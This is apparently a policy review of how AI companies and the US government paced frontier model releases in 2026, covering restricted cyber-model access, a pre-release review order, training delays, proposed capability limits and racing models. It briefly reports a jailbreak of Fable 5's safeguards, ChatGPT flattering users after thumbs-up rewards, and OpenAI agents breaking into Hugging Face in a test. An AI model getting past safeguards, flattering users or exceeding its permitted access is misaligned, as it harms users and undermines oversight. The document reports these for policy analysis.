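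The few organisations that Anthropic gave access to in April had a head start of about two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, described safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic relied on these safeguards to keep the public from using abilities it had reserved for those organisations.

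A company's claim that its own product is too dangerous to sell also serves as advertising, so an outside assessment is useful. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence, distinguishing between finding software flaws and exploiting them, which means turning them into working attacks. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but thought the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

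There was stronger evidence that the model could exploit known flaws than that it could find new ones, which supports keeping it from attackers more than it shows that the model helped defenders. Many organisations are slow to install repairs, so a model that quickly turns known flaws into attacks is dangerous even if it never discovers a new one. Project Glasswing would have been most valuable if the model found flaws that defenders had missed. Defenders also gain something from exploitation, because a working attack helps them decide which of many reported flaws to repair first.

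The seven months also give a rough idea of how long Anthropic could have restricted access before a rival made the restriction pointless. If other developers were following the trend, they would have reached a similar level around November. Anthropic restricted access for two months, less than a third of that time, so it could have waited longer, although no one outside the company could have been sure of that in June.

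### A review of up to 30 days

On 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. According to *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, the order set up a voluntary framework under which developers of certain advanced systems may give the federal government access before release. The review lasts up to 30 days and focuses on hacking ability and other national-security concerns.

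An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. The blog post *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* said the shorter limit was probably a good change, since 90 days is longer than a product cycle. Even 30 days is longer than the gap between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and longer than nearly all the testing windows that outside evaluators have disclosed.

Early readers disagreed about how much the order would change. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described the order as proof that the administration, which had briefly considered licences, had little appetite for regulating the industry. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics approved of keeping the review voluntary, but warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that classified benchmarks and federal determinations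 could turn it into "a de facto gatekeeping regime". The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that the order did not explain how the responsible agencies would find the staff and money to test advanced models.

### Nineteen days off the market

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to block foreign nationals, wherever they were, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the order came without warning in a secret letter, which Bloomberg published four days later. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. They returned on 1 July.

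According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, news reports said that the federal government and a company using the models had found a way around some of the safeguards. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, compared the two sides' very different accounts of how serious this was. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product before safety. Anthropic replied that a tester had found a narrow jailbreak, which exposed a handful of minor vulnerabilities. It said the government had already known about these and that they were also present in other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

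Anthropic's reply seems at odds with its claim in April that its AI's hacking ability was a leap beyond that of other models. The two statements could both be true if the jailbreak gave access to only a small part of Fable 5's abilities. Outsiders would need to see the jailbreak to judge that, but publishing it while the models were in use would have been reckless. The government's case also has a weakness, because the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability.

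Whoever was right, the episode reflects poorly on the testing that preceded it. Anthropic released the public model about two months after the restricted one, and someone found a way past the safeguards within three days. Wide use tends to expose jailbreaks quickly because many more people are trying to find them. But if government reviewers had looked for one during a 30-day review, they might have found it before any customer depended on the model.

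The withdrawal also relied on a new use of export controls, which normally govern the transfer of sensitive technology. People using Fable 5 received only its answers, not a copy of the model. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of the law unprecedented. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing in Lawfare, argued that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, and that the United States would do better to regulate it at home.

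### GPT-5.6 and the argument that this is licensing

On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE, quotes OpenAI as saying it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". The company accepted the process as the best route to a wider release, and by August GPT-5.6 was the default in ChatGPT.

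The June order expressly denies creating any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) nevertheless calls the result a de facto licensing system, arguing that a company in effect needs a licence if the government can keep its product off the market until officials are satisfied. The government did this to two leading developers within a fortnight in June. After the first case, every other developer knew what might happen if it declined a voluntary review.

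People with quite different politics came to the same conclusion. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that the steps together amounted to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said the author's earlier prediction of an involuntary preapproval regime came true on the day OpenAI confirmed the limits on GPT-5.6. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that officials had used export controls knowing that Anthropic could comply only by shutting everyone out. It added that Anthropic and other advocates of AI safety had long asked for something like this power.

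One objection is that the government did not use the same power in both cases. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under export control law, and the Brennan Center pointed out that the June order gave the department only a consultative role in developing the tests. OpenAI complied with a request, and a developer prepared for a legal fight and its consequences might still refuse the next request. "Licensing" is therefore a slightly loose term for the arrangement, which lacks the published criteria and appeal process of an ordinary licensing system.

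Conner noted in October that the administration had still not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner also asked whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, that could explain why the UK AI Security Institute did not test Mythos 5.1 before its September release.

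The government review changes less for consumer chatbots than the word "licensing" suggests. It gives part of the launch decision to people who do not profit from the launch, which no company's own safety board had done. But like the companies' own tests for catastrophic risk, it does not cover flattery or bad advice to someone in distress.

### Training, internal use and public release

By the summer, many people inside the companies wanted a slower pace but doubted that any company could slow down alone. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) agreed that companies had to improve their models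 more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up.

Anthropic's chief executive announced delays in a second essay on 30 November. One was a six-week delay in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic had also delayed some releases, for another reason and with no end date. News reports of the delays were confusing, because CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) began by saying that Anthropic was pausing the release of its latest model, as did a headline in Fortune, although the six weeks applied only to pretraining.

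| What Anthropic held back | The measure | The risk it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Pretraining of the next model put off from November to January or later | Theft of the model; a model that does not behave as intended |
| Internal use | One frontier model kept from full use by staff during further testing | Harmful actions by the model inside the company |
| Internal use for research | A trial 14-day wait before a new frontier model works on improving later ones | AI development speeding up beyond control |
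| Public release | General release of new frontier models paused until misuse filters improve | Customers using the model to do harm |

A company that delays pretraining a new model can still sell the models it has already trained. If it withholds a model from the public, its staff may still use that model to build the next one, and a thief could still copy it from the company's computers. The risk of theft begins as soon as there is something worth stealing, which is why Anthropic wanted better security in place before it started training.

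Only the case in the last row directly affects what chatbot users can get. Anthropic postponed some launches because it found that its misuse classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, were inadequate. CyberScoop quoted Amodei as saying they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". This is close to a blocking test in the ordinary sense. Five months earlier, the company had trusted safeguards of this general kind to contain Fable 5.

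Amodei did not say which launches Anthropic had postponed or what score the classifiers would need. Anthropic can therefore decide for itself when the pause is over, much as OpenAI's leaders decided in 2024 that a week was enough for GPT-4o. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture may now provide some outside check, because they are inside Anthropic with what it calls "employee-like access".

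### How much six weeks buys

StanislavKrym (2026) quoted the passage on the training delay in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and readers began to argue about it within hours. One asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and now need its computers for later stages of training anyway, in which case it would give up nothing by pausing. Another replied that the company was making several other sacrifices, and a third thought a whistleblower would expose the pause if it were a sham.

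Anthropic's staff reassignments are better evidence of a deliberate decision than the idle month in its training schedule, which might have happened by chance. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported from the essay that over recent months the company had moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

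Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the delay to dangerous capabilities at a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

The group got this figure from its computer model of how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. In the model, the group delayed one pretraining run by six weeks while the company's other research and development continued. Researchers can use those weeks to run experiments and improve their methods, so the final delay is only two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the effect.

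Amodei was describing how far the delay set Anthropic back relative to its rivals, while Lifland was describing how much time it gave the world. The central difficulty with pausing alone is that a company could give up much of its lead and hardly postpone the danger, particularly if its rivals carried on. The six weeks may still have been useful, since Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve its security and alignment, and the forecast does not measure whether it did.

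The same forecasters expected more from the waiting period before a new model can work on its successors. Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic would try 14 days.

| Waiting period, if applied throughout | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

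These are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes. Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, separately ran the group's model of AI progress to estimate when AI would far surpass humans. A 14-day wait delayed that point by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The delay is longer than the wait because the wait applies to each new AI model, but it is limited because researchers keep working during each wait with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Since both estimates come from the same model of AI progress, their agreement is little evidence that it is right.

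The mathematician Olle Häggström considered the 14-day wait too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had already compared the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing is to stop the car. He then assumed, optimistically in his view, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and the decisive point. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, which is not long to solve a problem that researchers have worked on for years.

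In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He hopes instead that other companies will copy Anthropic, and he wants Congress to require some of the same steps by law. The government would be able to block both releases and internal training, but through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (quoted by Lifland). Amodei had himself lost two models to a secret letter in June.

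Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan. This is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, because it reflects one morning's trading and followed weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption. Still, Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that safety measures might slow the company and affect its growth, and shareholders evidently did not rush to sell when one did. Perhaps they considered a six-week delay minor. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that Amodei denied any particular incident had prompted the decision, which may also have reassured them.

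### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted the whole industry to accept limits based on a shared measure, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 23 November in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later, on the day of Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea of limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would need safeguards in place before each step up, as Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

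Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) pointed out that they named no outside body to verify the limits they proposed.

Pachocki's proposed measure is perplexity, which captures how well a pretrained model predicts the next fragment of a text it has not seen. For each fragment, the model assigns a probability to what actually comes next. Developers take the logarithm of each probability, average the results and reverse the sign, which gives a number called the loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better for both:

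- loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(next fragment), for a text of *N* fragments
- perplexity = exp(loss)

Since GPT-3.5, OpenAI has tested its models on its own unpublished code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which, assuming natural logarithms, means it typically gave the correct next fragment of code a probability of about 37%. By the time the loss had fallen to about 0.76, a probability of about 47%, OpenAI's models were solving open problems in mathematics. The measure is attractive because it is a single number that improves fairly steadily and is available before a company has spent months on further training.

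Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own losses and offered to collaborate, but objected to using the measure as a limit for several reasons. Each company tests on its own code, so their scores are not comparable. A company whose code is more repetitive will get better scores even if its models are no more capable. Companies could adopt a common test, but a shared text is hard to keep out of training data, and Kaplan thought the measure was easy to game.

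Kaplan's more serious objection is that perplexity covers only pretraining, while much of a modern model's ability comes from the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan gave the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. They have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, so a limit on perplexity would have treated them as equals, but Anthropic's internal index of capability scores GPT-4o at 127 and o1 at 142.5.

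Kaplan feared that companies under such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thought might be "a more dangerous path". OpenAI saw a small example of this risk when rewards for thumbs-up clicks helped to make ChatGPT flatter its users. A cap on pretraining would not have applied to that update. OpenAI could answer that some limit is better than none and that companies could add a second measure for later training, but nobody has yet proposed one that rivals would trust each other to report.

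Anthropic benefits if a rival's measure is rejected, and Kaplan's index is Anthropic's own. But the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 does not depend much on that index, since OpenAI itself promoted o1 as far better at difficult reasoning. Kaplan's post also called for placing outside evaluators inside the companies, which neither of OpenAI's essays did.

### Sued from both sides

Companies that agree on limits with each other also face a legal risk that a company delaying a release on its own largely avoids. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

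American antitrust law generally requires proof of an agreement. Executives who make similar speeches have not necessarily reached one, and these companies were still competing, since OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra two weeks before the suit. The November proposals come closer to what the law forbids because Pachocki is openly asking rivals to agree on how capable their products may become. A good motive does not automatically excuse competitors who restrict what they sell.

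Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published answers from antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies that obeyed a limit set by Congress would face much less antitrust risk, because they would be following the law rather than coordinating with each other.

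Nonprofits have sued for the opposite purpose, to halt development. The families and states suing OpenAI over ChatGPT are asking for less, but their cases also make a hasty release more expensive. A company that tests its own chatbot for another month faces little risk from the antitrust suit and may reduce its risk from the others. It takes on antitrust risk when it first asks a rival to promise to do the same.

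## Models and an experiment on racing and safety

The record of chatbot releases cannot show how much competition by itself reduces safety, because no company has launched the same chatbot both with and without rivals. Researchers have therefore built mathematical models in which they can change the number of competitors and calculate the effect. In one recent experiment, volunteers also played rival companies. In the best-known model, more rivals usually mean more danger. A newer model, which uses data on sales of AI models, implies that competing companies release new versions too rarely.

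### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. The paper predates ChatGPT by nine years and is not about chatbots, but it suggests the model could apply to other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

The race has *n* teams. Each has a random capability, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *m*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

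A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, when the team does not care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any capability, not even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the real state of AI research in 2013, when teams knew what staff and computers they had but not how hard the problem was. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. Suppose that all the teams choose the same *s*, and one of them considers lowering it by a tiny amount ε:

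1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/*m*. The change matters only if the team would otherwise have lost by less than ε, which has a probability of about ε/*m* however many teams there are.
2. Each extra win is worth *se* to the team. Its own win has an expected value of *s* and a rival's win has an expected value of *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*.
3. The gain from cutting safety is therefore ε*se*/*m*.
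4. The cost is ε/*n*. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε.

At equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *se*/*m* = 1/*n*. This gives *s* = *m*/(*ne*), capped at 1. This is the paper's formula, with μ in place of *m*.

If *m* and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams each choose 0.2. The chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. No team gains by cutting safety, because they all cut it equally and each is as likely to win as if none had. With two teams, each would expect twice the payoff if both chose complete safety, but then either could do better by cutting safety a little.

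Halving the enmity or doubling *m* would remove the danger for two teams. When *m* is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, so a team gains little by skipping precautions. The equivalent question for a chatbot company is how much of a lead it could gain by dropping another week of tests.

### Why knowing more can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *e* is 1:

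| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *m* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *m* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *m* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *m* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, since it would rarely win otherwise. With two teams and *m* = 1, a team that knows it is strong is no more careful than it would be without any information about capabilities. A team of capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/2, so even the strongest possible team chooses only 0.5, the level every team chose when none of them had that information.

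When all the capabilities are public, the leader has to watch only the team in second place. If the leader is ahead by Δ, it can maintain a safety level of up to Δ/*e* before the second team finds it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. The leader's safety level therefore rises with the size of its lead, and a close race is dangerous however capable the teams are.

In this model, disaster is always least likely when no team knows any team's capability, but it is not always most likely when all capabilities are public. With two teams and both *m* and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50% if no capabilities are known, 78% if each team knows only its own and 67% if all are public. Adding teams can lower the risk when each knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. If *m* is 5 and *e* is 0.5, the chance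 of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

The teams in the model may lack information, but they never have false information, so none of the three cases covers OpenAI's probably mistaken belief in 2022 that Anthropic was about to launch a chatbot. The result concerns knowledge of capability rather than safety, so it doesn't count against publishing system cards. It is more relevant to the figures on model performance that Anthropic published in December 2026. However, Anthropic shared those figures as part of a discussion about agreed limits, and the teams in the model cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy about capabilities can make agreements harder to reach.

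### Where chatbot releases differ

The racing model has one winner, but several chatbot companies can succeed at once, and a lead does not last. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. The typical leading model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its initial growth, and newer models from rivals took about four fifths of the lost share. A company that loses one race can therefore try again a few months later, so each race matters less than in the racing model, though there are many more races.

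In the model, a single disaster also ends everything, and the team that causes it loses as much as anyone. Chatbots mostly cause harm in separate cases, and the company can keep selling its product afterward. Users and their families bear much of the loss unless a court makes the company pay. The model is probably too optimistic about chatbots in this respect, because its teams have a stronger reason to be careful than a company whose mistakes mainly hurt other people.

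The teams cannot repair anything either, whereas OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days. Repairs sound like a reason to worry less, but they also change how careful the teams choose to be. Suppose that a team can undo a share *r* of its failures before they do lasting harm, and that a repaired failure counts as a success. The same steps as before, with *m* = *e* = 1 and two teams, give these results:

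| Share of failures repaired | Safety level chosen | Chance of lasting disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 60% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 90% | 0 | 10% |

In an extension of the model that is not in the paper, repairs reduce the danger only if they catch more than half of all failures. If they catch fewer, the teams rely on them and cut their precautions by enough to cancel the benefit. Real companies have other reasons to test, but the extension shows why being able to roll back a release does not automatically make a race safer.

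Finally, the teams choose their safety level once, while real companies revise their plans as they watch each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) notes that companies in some later models also decide only once, and instead models a race that develops over time. It assumes a delay before a company's new abilities become visible to rivals and start to produce profit and risk. The delay in visibility is realistic, but the delay in risk is less so, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

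### An experiment with 338 players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited volunteers online, paired them and told each to act for a company in a technological race. The main analysis covers 338 participants.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A Safe move took a player forward 1 step and an Unsafe move 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also earned more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so it averaged nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

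Only the winner, or both players after a tie, risked losing all their earnings from the race. For a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

These rules make a very small lead valuable. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them makes a single Unsafe move, that player wins by half a step. Even in the 90% version, one Unsafe move in nine brings a risk of only 10%, so the player earns about 99 units on average. The other player can restore the tie by making an Unsafe move too.

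Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before they collected the data, and both failed. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both versions. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe moves, but it did not.

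The researchers added the 10% version after seeing how people had played the other two. Unsafe moves were more common in it, at 64%, but the players were also different, with about 69% of them South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. Once the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk, the differences between the versions were no longer statistically significant. In the 10% version, two players who always chose Unsafe could also expect slightly more than two who always chose Safe (61 units each against 59).

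The findings that give the paper its title come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they had not committed in advance to testing. Such patterns are more likely than the results of a planned test to be due to chance, and a new experiment is needed to confirm them.

The clearest pattern was that players tended to copy their rival. After a player's own Safe move, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had played Unsafe in the same round (a coefficient of 0.607), enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. But in the analysis that the researchers had registered in advance, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high (a coefficient of 0.282), and the result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. That analysis allowed for some pairs playing more riskily than others throughout, which may explain part of the gap. Copying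 is also a sensible reply under these rules, because a player who was level and has just fallen half a step behind needs an Unsafe move to catch up.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.3 times higher for each step they were behind. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out the player's first move. After other combinations of moves, the estimated effect was close to zero or in the opposite direction. The title "Falling behind drives unsafe development" is therefore too strong for these results.

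The players were individuals rather than companies. They were 28 years old on average and spent about 20 minutes on the study for a fixed £2 and a bonus of up to £5. They had no customers, regulators or safety staff, and an Unsafe move could not injure anyone outside the game. The experiment gives some reason to think that people in a race respond to what a rival has just done, which is consistent with OpenAI's "code red" after Gemini 3, but it cannot show how much testing a company would drop.

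Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which players imitate whichever strategies earn the most. When imitation was strong, the strategy that usually won at 10% maximum risk was to choose Unsafe every time. At 60% it was to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it was to start with Safe and then copy the rival. The clauses about rivals in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks are also conditional strategies. In the simulation, the conditional strategy that started with Safe did best only when careless players faced a high risk of losing their own winnings, which suggests that such clauses work better if companies have to pay for the harm they cause. However, the simulation matched the real players' choices only when it included a great deal of randomness.

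In a follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the game in place of the people, in groups of two to five. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of competitors. But the models behaved very differently from one another, and some could recite the rules but lost track of who was ahead. Changing the labels on the two choices could also change how a model played. These results are a reason not to use language models as stand-ins for people or companies, and they provide little evidence about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous.

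### Would a planner release more often?

In the race models, speed is mainly a source of danger. Economists also count what buyers gain from getting a better product sooner. Zhang and colleagues used their sales data to estimate how strongly buyers prefer more capable models, and then built a game with two equal companies. The technology improves steadily, and each month each company either pays a fixed cost to release an up-to-date model or keeps its current one as it becomes outdated.

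They compared the competing companies with a cartel, which maximises the two companies' joint profit, and with a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who also counts the benefit to buyers. The table shows releases per company per year. The last column uses a lower estimate of the benefit to buyers.

| Cost of a release, as a share of annual market revenue | Cartel | Competing companies | Planner | Planner, lower benefit |
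|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 4 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.6% | 3 | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| 4% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 6% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4 | 2.4 |

Competition encourages too many releases because a new model takes customers from the rival, which profits the company without benefiting society. But buyers also get a better model for less than it is worth to them, and companies release too rarely when they ignore that extra benefit. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the first effect is about three quarters the size of the second under ordinary pricing, so the companies release less often than the planner would. At costs between 1% and 3% of revenue, the competing companies did not settle into a stable pattern, so the game gives no figure for them in that range.

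This result goes against the idea that competition always makes releases too frequent, but only if harm from unsafe releases is left out. The game includes evaluation and safety work in the fixed cost of a release but has no term for that harm. The planner therefore treats a week of testing purely as an expense, and skipping it would only lower a company's cost.

The table shows roughly how much harm would change the answer. Suppose each release costs 0.6% of annual revenue and also causes expected harm worth 3.4%. The planner counts both, for a total cost of 4%, and releases four times a year, as often as competing companies that pay the 0.6% and ignore the harm. If the harm were any greater, the companies could be releasing too often. In a market worth $100 billion a year, 3.4% is $3.4 billion per release, which is the expected cost of a 1% chance of a $340 billion disaster. With the lower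 estimate of buyers' benefit, it would take less harm to make the companies release too often.

The sales data also come from software developers who can switch models easily, not from people using ChatGPT or Claude in an app. Some app users do not want the newest model, as OpenAI learned when it removed GPT-4o. The comparison with a cartel is still useful for judging the companies' proposals to slow down together. In this game, two companies that agree to release less often make more money, and buyers lose. An agreement among real companies could be worth the loss to buyers if it prevented enough harm, but the companies would profit whether or not it did.

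### Letting defenders go first

A company can also choose who gets a model first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this choice for AI that can find and exploit software flaws. A developer can release such a system to everyone at once, withhold it from everyone, or give it to defenders a number of weeks before the public.

During those weeks, defenders race to fix the same flaws that attackers are trying to exploit. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take up to nine weeks to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write a working attack, or work backwards from a patch that the defender has already shipped. Each step may take several attempts, one a week, and a better model raises the chance that an attempt succeeds.

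The estimates for Anthropic's models show why the order of access matters. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p* each week, the average wait is 1/*p* weeks. An attacker with Claude Mythos Preview has a 0.31 probability each week of finding a flaw and, after that, a 0.26 probability each week of writing an attack, so the two steps take about 7 weeks on average. A defender with the same model takes about 10 weeks to ship a patch. If the attacker has only the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, the attack takes nearly 12 weeks on average, and the race becomes roughly even.

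Giving both sides a better model at the same time does not help the defender much. Landolt and colleagues calculated that the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 when both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, while the defender's losses barely changed. Withholding the new model from both sides does not give the defender an advantage either. The best policy for Mythos Preview was to give defenders exclusive access for 24 weeks, which lowered the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27.

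Anthropic's partners had about two months before Fable 5 came out. That looks short compared with the game's 24 weeks, but Fable 5 had safeguards that the game leaves out. The 24-week figure also depends on the game's setup, and falls to 12 if the two sides are fighting over one flaw instead of two. Landolt and colleagues assumed a value for what a week's delay costs a developer because they had no data on it, and they took the success rates from a panel of experts simulated by GPT-5.1. When they varied those rates, early access for defenders remained the best choice in 80–95% of trials, so the case for some head start is stronger than the case for any particular length.

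A head start also helps only if someone can fix the target in time. Software companies can patch a browser before attackers get the model, but no equivalent fix protects a lonely or suicidal user from a chatbot's bad advice. To prevent those harms, the chatbot's developer has to fix the chatbot.

This game also leaves out competition, and its developer values the defenders' losses as if they were its own. A company that cared less about those losses would choose a shorter head start, and so would one that lost customers with every week of delay. A rival could also end the head start early. If another company released an equally capable model to everyone in week 10, attackers would have what they needed, and the first company would not help defenders by waiting another 14 weeks.

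## Can release do the work of testing? The arguments on both sides

Companies say that by releasing early they learn how a chatbot fails in ordinary use, a benefit that the racing models leave out. OpenAI bases much of its case for iterative deployment on this benefit. If OpenAI is right, cutting a few weeks of testing may do little harm, because the public will find what the testers missed and the company will fix it.

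### OpenAI's case for releasing early

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued for gradually releasing the systems leading up to AGI (artificial general intelligence), which it defined as AI that is generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wrote that most expert predictions had been wrong, so planning without real-world experience was very difficult. It preferred to release weaker systems and learn from them while the stakes were fairly low, to avoid having only "one shot to get it right" with a very powerful one. It also argued that gradual releases would give people and governments time to understand the technology and regulate it.

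On this view, holding models back is risky too. If a company improves its models in private for two years and then releases the newest, schools, courts and employers have to adapt to two years of progress at once. According to the Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, people prepare better when they have "concrete AIs to think about".

The argument for testing through release depends on how AI progresses. OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment*, in early 2025, that it used to expect a sudden jump from toy problems to world-changing systems. Experience with existing models would teach little about such a jump, so OpenAI treated GPT-2 with caution out of proportion to its apparent power. It now expects continuous progress, in which working with each model helps prepare for the next and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

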